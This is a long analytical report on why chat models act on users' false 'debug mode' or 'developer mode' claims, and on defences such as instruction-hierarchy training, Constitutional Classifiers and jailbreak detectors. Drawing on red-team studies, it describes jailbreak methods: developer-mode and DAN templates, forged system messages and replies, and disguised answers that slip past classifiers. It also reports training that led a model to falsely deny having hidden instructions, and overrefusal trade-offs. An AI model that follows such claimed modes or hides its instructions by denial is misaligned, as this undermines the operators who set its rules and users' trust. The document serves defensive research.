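Later rules in a long system prompt may also lose some of their special status. Ye and colleagues examined 160 conflicts between system and user instructions and compared how strongly the model represented each instruction as system or user text. This comparison predicted which instruction the model would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A visitor's claim could therefore override the shop's rule because the model represents the rule only weakly as a system instruction, even if the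 claim never looks like one.

The experiment doesn't fully separate role confusion from other effects. Rewriting the false reasoning may have made it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to the role it resembled. The probe results also come from only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For debug-mode requests, a useful test would measure the model's hidden states as it processes the claim. If the claim still changed the model's behavior when the model clearly represented it as user text, something other than role confusion would have to be the cause.

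### Learned associations with debugging

The wording of a debug-mode request might also affect the response. A model's original training text includes software manuals, forum posts and logs, where detailed technical output often follows a line that turns on debugging. A model could respond to a claimed debug mode with similar output, even if it recognised that the claim came from a user. This is a hypothesis, with no direct evidence from debug-mode prompts.

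Some indirect evidence suggests that claiming a mode can change what a model does. Ye and colleagues note that before developers added formal role markers, users typed speakers' names in front of each line so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing it with another one. Plain text was enough to change the kind of output the model produced. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models that also behaved differently when given a phrase, but the researchers created that connection deliberately.

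The hypothesis explains disclosure requests better than unlock requests, because debugging modes in ordinary software often display logs and settings but rarely lift content restrictions, such as a ban on offensive jokes. It would also explain why a model might respond with a convincing but invented log, since it could learn what a log looks like from training text that doesn't contain the application's real data.

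Researchers could test this by replacing "debug" with a made-up word without changing the description of the state. If the made-up mode worked just as well, familiarity with debugging would not be the cause. Yu and colleagues found that renaming the character in a successful jailbreak made little difference, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. But their prompt used a fictional character, so the result may not apply to the name of a software state.

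### Committing to an answer from its first words

A required format could make compliance more likely by controlling how the reply begins. Once the model has written the title of a configuration report, a list of settings is a more natural continuation than an apology. In the equation for the probability of a reply, fixing the first few words changes the probabilities of everything after them.

Control experiments by Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that a required opening or format can affect whether a model complies. GPT-4 answered seven harmful requests when told to begin with a compliant sentence and two when told to begin with a greeting. It answered 11 when told to use JSON, with no mode claim. But GPT-4 still refused 25 requests when told to begin with a compliant sentence, so a required opening often isn't enough.

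*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined a different attack that adds a string of text found by automated search. When the researchers copied internal signals from successful attacks into failed ones, at the point where the user's message ends and the reply begins, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Extending the change into the reply helped a little more, mainly within the first few tokens. The result supports the idea that the beginning of an answer is important, but it doesn't show that a demand for a report works through the same internal process.

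Structured prompts also remain effective on recent systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks based on role play and templates, and those using wrappers and schemas, had the highest average success rates. Wrappers and schemas put a request inside a fixed structure. The benchmark's categories don't isolate the effect of a prompt's opening words or of a debug-mode claim.

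The long developer-mode template is a problem for a simple version of this explanation. It asks for an ordinary answer first and an unrestricted one second, so the model can refuse in the first and still comply in the second. The label before the second answer may let the model start afresh. Researchers could test this by removing only the label from the template, then adding it to a prompt that doesn't mention a mode.

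### Claims that the exchange is only a test

People often say that a debug-mode request is for testing, which might lead a model to treat its answer as harmless because nobody will use it. This is related to *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Recognising a test could instead make a model refuse more often if it has learned to associate certain questions with safety tests, because refusing is usually the right answer in those tests.

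Testing is an ordinary reason to ask for unusual output, so an increase in compliance wouldn't by itself show that the model expected no consequences. The furniture shop's staff might need to see an incorrect recommendation to find out why the assistant made it, and a helpful model should often cooperate.

One attack in *Jailbroken* used a similar stated purpose. It asked the model to continue a dataset for classifying inappropriate content and supplied examples of harmful requests with answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 17 of the 32 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo to two and Claude to none. The examples and the JSON format could have produced much of GPT-4's result, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the stated purpose. Microsoft's Skeleton Key has the same limitation because it combined a claim about a safe research setting with an instruction to add warnings instead of refusing.

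In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, an absurd justification worked nearly as well as a plausible one when the false reasoning had the right style. If claims of testing worked the same way, they could change what a model does without the model concluding anything about consequences. But a user's claim about a test doesn't normally imitate the model's own reasoning.

An experiment could ask a model the same questions but tell it either that testers will delete the answers, that safety evaluators will grade them, or that a customer will act on them. If the model complied more only when told the answers would be deleted, that would support the idea that expected consequences matter. If it complied at similarly high rates in the first two conditions, the general pretext of testing would be a better explanation.

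### Separating the claim from the rest of the prompt

The developer-mode template that Shen and colleagues printed contains many other instructions, so its success rate doesn't isolate the effect of the mode claim. Damianakis and Psounis likewise found that attacks in public collections of prompt injections usually combined several techniques.

*JailbreakLens* (2024) comes closer than these studies to testing the parts separately. The researchers sorted the sentences in jailbreak prompts from 2023 into eight types, such as descriptions of a character, tasks, and restrictions on the answer. Of the 32 sentences in the two sudo-mode prompts, 15 described the character or system the model was supposed to be, so a prompt that seemed to rely on a mode could contain a lot of persona description.

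The software could delete a component, rephrase it or replace it with another type, and then test the new prompt. In a case study, a security expert used it to test changes to a successful role-play template on GPT-3.5. Deleting or replacing the character description reduced success much more than changing any other part, and the expert found similar results for some other prompts. The study gives no separate figures for these changes. None of its eight component types covers a claim about the system's mode, so the result supports the importance of persona descriptions but doesn't measure the effect of such a claim.

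*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) looks for prompt features that cause jailbreaks. The features it identifies include the number of steps in the task and a positive persona. Strengthening such features in failed prompts improved the results, by a reported 18.38 per cent on one model. A long developer-mode template could contain both features, and they may also contribute to its success.

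Wei and colleagues tested two templates that claimed developer mode, one of which also asked for a rant and then a set phrase dismissing it. With the extra text, successes out of 32 rose from 25 to 31 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 17 to 16 on GPT-4. The addition seems to have helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo and made little difference on GPT-4. Neither template omitted the mode claim, so the comparison can't show what the claim added.

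An *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part at a time, could measure this. McHugh argues for describing attacks by components partly so that testers can vary them separately. Researchers could write prompts with every combination of four parts: a mode claim, a persona, a list of permissions and a required format. This gives 16 versions, eight with the claim and eight without it. The average effect of the claim would be

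D = (1/8) Σ [s(1, z) − s(0, z)]

Here z is one of the eight combinations of the other parts, s(1, z) is the success rate with the claim, and s(0, z) is the rate without it. A D of 0.10 would mean the claim raised the success rate by ten percentage points on average. The researchers should also report the eight differences separately, because the claim might have no effect alone but raise the rate when the prompt includes a list of permissions.

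Removing part of a prompt also shortens it, so each missing part would need to be replaced with neutral text of similar length. Another version could announce an irrelevant change, such as a new screen colour, to test whether any announcement about the system has an effect. Graders would need to check that unlocked answers were useful and that disclosed text was real.

The experiment would need more questions than many early studies used. If each of two prompts is tested on 32 questions and succeeds about half the time, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 25 percentage points. With the 313 questions in StrongREJECT, it falls to about eight points. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on several models, because the same developer-mode template succeeded 25 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo and never on Claude v1.3.

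## How are models taught to disregard a claimed mode?

Developers write rules about whose instructions take priority, then train the model on conversations in which instructions conflict. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who announces a debug mode still has only a user's authority, so the announcement can't cancel an instruction from the application's builder. In a 2026 OpenAI experiment, this kind of training cut paid attackers' success rate from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent of tasks. This training can also make a model refuse harmless questions about its instructions and harmless requests that resemble a jailbreak.

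### OpenAI's order of authority

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. System instructions, which only OpenAI can give, come next, followed by developer instructions and then user instructions. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation alone can override them. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this order in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

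Each instruction has the authority level of the message that contains it. The furniture shop's rule against mentioning Friday's sale is a developer instruction. The visitor's paragraph about diagnostics is a user message, even if he does work on the web team. If he writes the claim as a block of JSON or XML to make it look official, it loses even a user's authority, because OpenAI tells models to treat text in those formats as information, not instructions.

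OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules, whether those messages use commands, moral appeals, logical arguments or a new persona. A claim that the usual rules are suspended is one such attempt to influence it. The prohibition also covers the model's own previous messages. In 2023, researchers trying to get personal data from ChatGPT inserted a forged reply acknowledging that the jailbreak was active. Under the current rules, that reply should not change how the model interprets its higher-level rules.

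If the shop's web team has put a debug phrase in the system prompt, it counts as a developer instruction, and the model should follow it unless a root or system rule forbids the result.

Some hidden context would stay off limits even if the visitor's claim were true. According to OpenAI, developers may not know what its system messages contain, or that they exist. OpenAI also withholds a model's hidden reasoning from developers and users, except possibly in summary. It does so partly because the reasoning may include content that breaks the rules and partly for competitive reasons. The Model Spec has a separate rule against revealing privileged information, and in September 2025 OpenAI clarified the spec's wording on the confidentiality of system and developer messages.

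### When a user's claim still counts

In one Model Spec example, a model is told in a system message that it is in a special "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The user then asks for something that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance. The model should refuse, because the prohibition is a root rule, which even a system message can't override. OpenAI adds that unrestricted models are useful for safety testing, but that the models it releases to the public should follow the Model Spec. Genuine testers would therefore need a different model, as they would under verified access.

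The example is easy because the model should refuse that request in any mode. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, criticises the examples in general because the right answer is often obvious, so they don't show where the limits are. A harder case would be a visitor who claims a debug mode and then asks for something mildly confidential, such as which brand the shop prefers.

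OpenAI doesn't want models to disbelieve everything users say about themselves. If a user says he runs a small shop and asks about common shoplifting methods, the model should list them without detailed instructions, but it should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse such answers. It also tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

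The shopkeeper's claim is evidence about why he is asking, but it doesn't give him power over anyone else's instructions. A debug-mode claim is usually meant to give the user that power. The assistant could believe everything the visitor says about himself and still have no reason to ignore the furniture shop's rules.

For some subjects, the model shouldn't supply new restricted material even for research that seems legitimate. It also shouldn't write political persuasion tailored to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because anyone could then evade the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A claim of research or testing in an unlock request has the same weakness, since a dishonest user can make it as easily as an honest one.

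OpenAI's rules for agents cover the related claim that an exchange is only a test. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, a model should act as though its actions will have real effects, even if it is probably in a simulation or an evaluation. If the furniture shop's assistant could issue refunds, a customer shouldn't get one more easily by saying that the refund system is in test mode.

These are descriptions of intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match them.

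### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that a model's behaviour may fall short of the document.

Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank possible answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Azar describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, though the constitution also contains absolute limits, such as a ban on help with biological weapons.

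A rule that mentioned only "debug mode" could miss a user who claimed that the assistant was undergoing maintenance. The reason for the rule is that the model can't check such claims, and real staff have other ways to get what they need. A model that had learned this reason, and not just the rule, could disregard both claims. But a model that weighs reasons may also be easier to argue with, and debug-mode requests often include a plausible reason.

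### Why ignoring an honest claim costs little

The case for disregarding these claims doesn't depend on most of them being false. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is genuine, R the cost of turning away a genuine member of staff, and A the average cost of accepting a false claim. Accepting is the cheaper policy only if

(1 − p) × A < p × R, which means p > A / (A + R)

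Suppose that when the assistant ignores a real member of the furniture shop's web team, he loses £5 worth of time opening the system prompt in the shop's own software instead. Suppose also that each false claim the assistant accepts costs the shop £200 on average. With these invented numbers, the assistant should accept a claim only if it is more than 97.6 per cent likely to be genuine.

If 10 out of 100 claims were genuine, rejecting all 100 would cost the shop £50 and accepting all 100 would cost £18,000. Even if 90 were genuine, rejecting them all would be cheaper, at £450 compared with £2,000. The proportion of genuine claims would probably fall if the assistant started accepting claims, because impostors would hear that the method worked, while the web team would have no reason to use it more often.

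The calculation changes when a claim asks the assistant to be more careful. Suppose someone who says he is from the web team tells it to stop explaining how to fix shelves to walls because a batch of brackets is faulty. If he is lying and the assistant complies, he has mostly deprived himself of some advice, at an invented cost of £2. If he is telling the truth and the assistant ignores him, a customer could be hurt, at an average cost of, say, £100. The assistant should then comply if the claim is more than about 2 per cent likely to be true. He could also have made the same request as an ordinary customer.

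This shortcut is safe only when the restriction affects the person who asked for it. A false safety notice in a product review could stop the assistant from helping other customers. Anthropic's old refusal test string had a similar flaw. It could only make Claude stop, but anyone who planted it could interrupt a service.

The low cost of rejection also depends on staff having another channel. If an engineer had lost access to the shop's software during a serious fault, turning him away might cost £2,000 instead of £5. The threshold would then fall from 97.6 to about 9 per cent. The shop would do better to give him a working emergency login than to have the assistant guess whether he was telling the truth.

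### Training on conflicting instructions

Models need training to follow a written order of authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described how OpenAI had trained a model this way. They argued that models were giving a stranger's text the same priority as the system prompt, like a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. Their hierarchy had three main levels: system messages, which at the time came from the application's builder, then user messages, then content from third parties such as web pages. Their example of a jailbreak begins by announcing that safe mode is off.

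The researchers divided lower-level instructions into two groups. An *aligned* instruction is compatible with the higher-level ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish. A *misaligned* instruction conflicts with them or is unrelated to the assistant's job. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if possible and otherwise refuse.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how aligned training examples were created. A language model wrote requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. Each request was then split into separate instructions, which were placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The model being trained learned to produce the answer that a model would give if the whole request had been in the system message. This taught it to follow user instructions that don't conflict with higher-level ones.

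For misaligned examples, a language model wrote system messages containing rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages designed to get those rules broken. The target was now the answer the model would have given without seeing the user's instruction. When the model learns to imitate such an answer, the process can be written as

y* ~ f₀(y | s), then minimise L = −log f(y* | s, u)

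Here, s is the system message, u is the conflicting instruction, and y* is the target answer, which the model f₀ generates from s alone. The model being trained, f, receives both s and u. The loss L falls as f gives more probability to y*, so f learns to answer as though u weren't there. For some examples, the researchers instead generated answers repeatedly until another model judged that one followed the rule. When the user's message contained nothing else to answer, as when the user only told the model that it was now DAN, the target was a refusal.

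Tasks such as translation needed a different approach, because everything in the user's message was meant to be translated. In one test, the text included a heading announcing new instructions and a command to output a particular phrase. A model without the training obeyed the command, while the trained model translated both the heading and the command into Spanish.

The researchers also wrote examples teaching the model to refuse requests for the system prompt but answer basic questions about it, such as whether the model had a browser. One target answer was false. If a user asked what was in the first message of the chat, the model learned to reply that the user's question was the first message. A model trained this way may deny having hidden instructions when it has them, so an outsider can't rely on its denial any more than on a system prompt it might have invented.

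### The 2024 results

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and on ordinary tasks. The model first learned to imitate the target answers, then went through reinforcement learning based on human preferences. A comparison model had similar training without the hierarchy examples.

The hierarchy training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63 per cent and to jailbreaks by more than 30 per cent. It also helped against attempts to extract a password. The researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks and password extraction out of the training examples, so they took the improvement on both as evidence that the model had learned a general rule.

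One password test closely resembled a disclosure request. The system prompt contained a secret password and told the model not to reveal it. The user's message was written to look like a note from the system, and it said that the chat was exempt from the normal security rules and that the user was authorised. The comparison model gave the password, but the trained model refused. This single published example doesn't show how often such claims succeed.

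Wallace and colleagues measured extraction fairly leniently, counting a leak only when the answer contained more than half the words in the system prompt. The furniture shop's assistant would probably pass if it disclosed only one sentence about Friday's sale.

The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, the highest level in their hierarchy. A model that only ranked instructions by role would have been more likely to obey them there than at a lower level. The training may have taught the model to disregard text that looked like an attack, wherever it appeared. One set of jailbreaks came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that also hosted developer-mode prompts, so the test may have included some of those.

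Wallace and colleagues also tried describing the hierarchy in the comparison model's system prompt. This was much less effective than training, though using both sometimes gave the best results. A builder who only adds a sentence telling the model to ignore claims of special modes should therefore expect less protection than training provides.

### Training against an attacker

In *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI project, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried to fix several problems with this kind of training. They point out that a model can fail a test because the task is too hard, even if it understands whose instruction to follow. A model used as a judge may also grade the answer wrongly. And a model can score well on secrecy by refusing every request that mentions a password.

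They define the correct behaviour by narrowing down the set of acceptable responses, starting with the highest level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed after the higher levels' instructions are applied, Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the next level's instruction, and ∩ means the responses in both sets. If no response is in both sets, the model ignores the lower-level instruction.

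In the furniture shop, the developer message first rules out every response that mentions Friday's sale. If the visitor asks for a numbered list of sofas, the assistant should give him the list, since it can do so without mentioning the sale. If he asks for a complete report of its instructions, any accurate report would mention the sale, so no response can satisfy both messages and the assistant should not fulfil his request. His claim about diagnostics doesn't change this, because the model applies the developer's restriction before it considers his message.

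Guo and colleagues built simple tasks around such conflicts. A system message might ban certain words, require valid JSON or give the model a secret PIN, and a short computer program could check whether the response complied. For each task, a second language model without safety restrictions acted as the attacker. It wrote a lower-level message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training received a reward for each response that passed the check. As that model improved, the attacker had to find better messages.

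Some tasks penalised unnecessary refusals. In one, the model had to guard a PIN, and the user originally asked for a dummy PIN for testing. The attacker rewrote harmless requests like this to look forbidden, and the model lost the reward if it refused. The model therefore had to work out whether an answer would break the rule, rather than refuse whenever someone mentioned testing or a PIN.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-level instruction in an average of 94.1 per cent of responses across 16 tests, up from 84.1 per cent. On one set of conflicts between developers and users, the share rose from 83 to 95 per cent. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86 per cent.

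The researchers also tested an impersonation attack, in which the lower-level message contains forged system messages that give the attacker authority. This resembles a debug-mode request because it claims that higher-level rules have changed. The trained model was significantly more robust to this attack, even though the researchers had not built it into the training. However, the training attacker could try many strategies and may have produced similar messages on its own.

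### What determined attackers could still do

Fixed tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their messages after each failure. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the models and let these people keep revising their messages. For each combination of model and task type, the successful attackers shared a bonus, usually $510.

| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
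|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini with hierarchy training | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |

The training made attacks much less likely to succeed, even though people tried harder against the trained model. They still succeeded on roughly one task in nine. That per-task rate is the better estimate for someone who spends an afternoon rewriting a debug-mode prompt, and the per-attempt rate is better for someone who pastes one in once. Neither rate is specific to claimed modes, and many of the tasks only required getting the model to use a banned word or the wrong format.

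Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved model. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose, so the training had left weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find.

### Reasoning about a written policy

A model that reasons before answering can compare a request with a written policy instead of relying only on patterns it learned from examples. It could note that the visitor's claim about diagnostics is in a user message, find the shop's rule in the developer message, and conclude that the rule still applies. This could help when the wording is unfamiliar, because the model would need to recognise the conflict rather than the phrase.

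Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by writing a safety policy for each category of forbidden content and putting it in the system message. With that policy in place, GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent after hierarchy training, and the model remained about as helpful. They suggest that training taught the model to recognise a forbidden request as a conflict between the user and the system message.

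For an unlock request, this would mean that a falsely claimed mode couldn't override the policy. But the experiment didn't test the model without reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning helped. Results for false claims of authority also weren't reported separately.

Attackers can also forge a model's reasoning, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. A model that has learned the correct policy may still apply it badly if it treats an attacker's text as its own conclusion.

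### Tests outside OpenAI

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives scores above 99 per cent on conflicts between two levels of authority, including attempts to extract system prompts. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts those scores with results from a new test involving many more levels. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 per cent right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4 per cent.

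The researchers had removed combinations of instructions that no model could satisfy, and human reviewers found more than 80 per cent of the test sound, so mistakes in it can't explain most of the low scores. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did better than smaller ones, but the largest reached only 34.1 per cent.

A debug-mode request typed into a chat box usually involves a conflict between only two or three levels, so these scores don't mean that it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The results matter more for an agent that takes instructions from a company, several departments, a customer and other agents, because someone could falsely claim to be at any of those levels. The comparison with the system card also involves two different models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

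Even with two levels, Zheng and colleagues' results on system prompts and Ye and colleagues' results on role confusion are less reassuring than OpenAI's. A model can score well on familiar attacks and still have either weakness.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that no earlier published method had trained more than three or four levels or adjusted the training loss for the seriousness of a violation. It proposes five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious. IH-Challenge, by comparison, checks only whether a response passes, so using a banned word and revealing a PIN count equally as failures, although in the expected-cost example revealing a PIN could be far worse.

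### Refusing honest questions

A model can disregard a claimed mode and still answer the rest of the message. If the furniture visitor says that the assistant is in developer mode and asks for the width of a sofa, the assistant should tell him the width. It should also explain what a debug flag does, or how to find ChatGPT's real Developer mode, if asked. A model that has learned to treat the words themselves as suspicious may refuse all of these requests.

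Wallace and colleagues found that early hierarchy training made their model less likely than the comparison model to answer basic questions about the system prompt and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. It answered other harmless requests almost as often. They had designed the tests for both exceptions to be difficult and expected little effect on normal use, but a programmer who asks whether an assistant has a browser tool is asking a basic question about the system prompt. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 had shown an extreme version of the problem with jailbreak lookalikes when it refused simple arithmetic inside an old jailbreak template.

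Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off by leaving out the tasks that penalised unnecessary refusals. All scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training tasks | Obeying higher-level instructions | Answering harmless requests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the tasks penalising refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

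Without those tasks, the model was slightly safer and followed the hierarchy slightly better, but it was much less useful. A developer who looked only at the first and third scores would choose the training method that is worse for most customers.

The full training still lowered some scores. On a separate test of harmless requests, the score barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. But when graders compared the model's answers with those of OpenAI's older o1 model, its win rate fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers call these slight regressions. The drops could be due to extra refusals, a less appealing style or something else.

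None of these tests measures how often models refuse honest questions about debugging or developer settings. The system-prompt questions used by Wallace and colleagues come closest, and the later training deliberately rewarded answers to requests that only looked forbidden. Builders can test an assistant for both problems by claiming a mode to request something confidential, then using the same words to request only what the user is allowed to have.

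## What can be done outside the model?

Software around a chat model can check the messages it receives and the answers it gives, and can keep secrets and permissions out of its reach. These measures can work even when the model acts on a false claim of a debug mode. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, screening prompts and answers with separate models raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14 to 95 per cent. A provider's screening covers only the subjects the provider has chosen, such as weapons, so application builders still have to protect their own data.

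### Why an output check can work whatever mode the prompt claims

A *classifier* is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. An input classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the main model is writing it and can stop it partway.

Suppose someone pastes a question about chemical weapons into a developer-mode template, and the main model starts to answer. The template has changed what the model is likely to write, but an output classifier that receives only the answer gives it the same score whether the user claimed a debug mode, played a character or just asked. To get past the classifier, the user would also have to make the model disguise the answer.

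An output classifier that doesn't see the question can miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. An input classifier can catch some of these cases, but it has to judge wording that the attacker controls.

When a request seeks confidential information, the output is harder to screen. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in any conversation, but a sentence about a furniture sale is secret only because the shop hasn't announced the sale yet. A provider's general classifier doesn't have that information, so the shop needs its own check.

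### Anthropic's first system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built an input classifier and an output classifier from a written list of permitted and restricted content. They call the list a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. Their chemical-weapons list permits explaining school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

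A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each item on the list. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples, and put some of them inside known jailbreaks, so the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also added ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

The output classifier makes a new estimate after every token. Its training minimises

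L = λ L_text + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as the estimate moves away from y, and the sum covers every position in the answer. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a working language model, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced pₜ with the highest estimate up to token t, because stopping an answer can't be undone.

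The researchers tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They offered attackers up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of the attackers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Some attackers used role play and templates such as DAN, but the researchers didn't find established all-purpose jailbreaks among the successful attacks.

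The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. The test also exposed a software fault. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but the researchers then found that the server had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and tested them on chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of training, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. The 95 per cent figure may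 be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the blocking thresholds partly by how well they worked on their own collection of jailbreaks.

The researchers also measured the effects of the classifiers and refusal training separately, by rerunning a random tenth of the prompts from the attack on the prototype. About 16 per cent succeeded on a model without safety training and 14 per cent on one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5 per cent. Refusal training made little difference here, probably because people had already rewritten their questions to avoid a refusal.

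### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. Under two attacks that combined them, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

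To fix this, they used an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation. This gives up some of the isolation described above, because the classifier now also reads any claim of a developer mode. In their tests, the benefit of the extra context outweighed the loss of isolation, but it raised the cost of screening by half.

They recovered the cost by screening in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates

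pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the model's hidden states at token t, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model calculates its hidden states anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. An answer that ends in a weapons recipe may begin with a harmless greeting, so the training gives little weight to positions where the probe's score is low. It also averages scores over 16 tokens to prevent one odd word from causing an alarm.

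If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, taken before σ:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier.

The next table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

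| System | Screening cost (first system = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is much better established than the improvement in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

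Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, using the 0.38 per cent from 2025 as the baseline. The drop is about a third when compared with the retrained version of the first system in the table. The 0.05 per cent includes any real attacks the system flagged, so false refusals were at most 500 in a million queries.

No one in the bounty programme found a single method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find such methods for the version with two classifiers in stages, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also found some way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

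### Detectors trained on known templates

An input check that takes less compute is a detector trained on jailbreaks that people have already shared. The long developer-mode template is a good target because many people copy it with few changes. In 2023, GPT-3.5 seemed to recognise old templates even when they contained harmless questions. But people keep revising their prompts, so a detector trained only once becomes less accurate.

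In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, where the most popular entry on 9 June was a developer-mode template. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

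They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current detector labelled the week's prompts, the researchers added them to the training set as if the labels were correct, and they trained a new detector on everything collected so far. To compare the methods fairly, they set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts. The unchanged detector caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the retrained one caught 99.7 per cent, the same as a detector retrained on human labels.

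The self-trained detector couldn't get false alarms down to 0.1 per cent when it started with only one week of human-labelled data. When the researchers also retrained it every two months instead of every week, it did no better than a detector they never retrained. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about didn't help either.

These results are probably better than a provider would get. The researchers created 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing from 76 Jailbreak Chat prompts and adding a different harmful question to each copy, so the detector saw many of the same templates week after week. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to avoid it.

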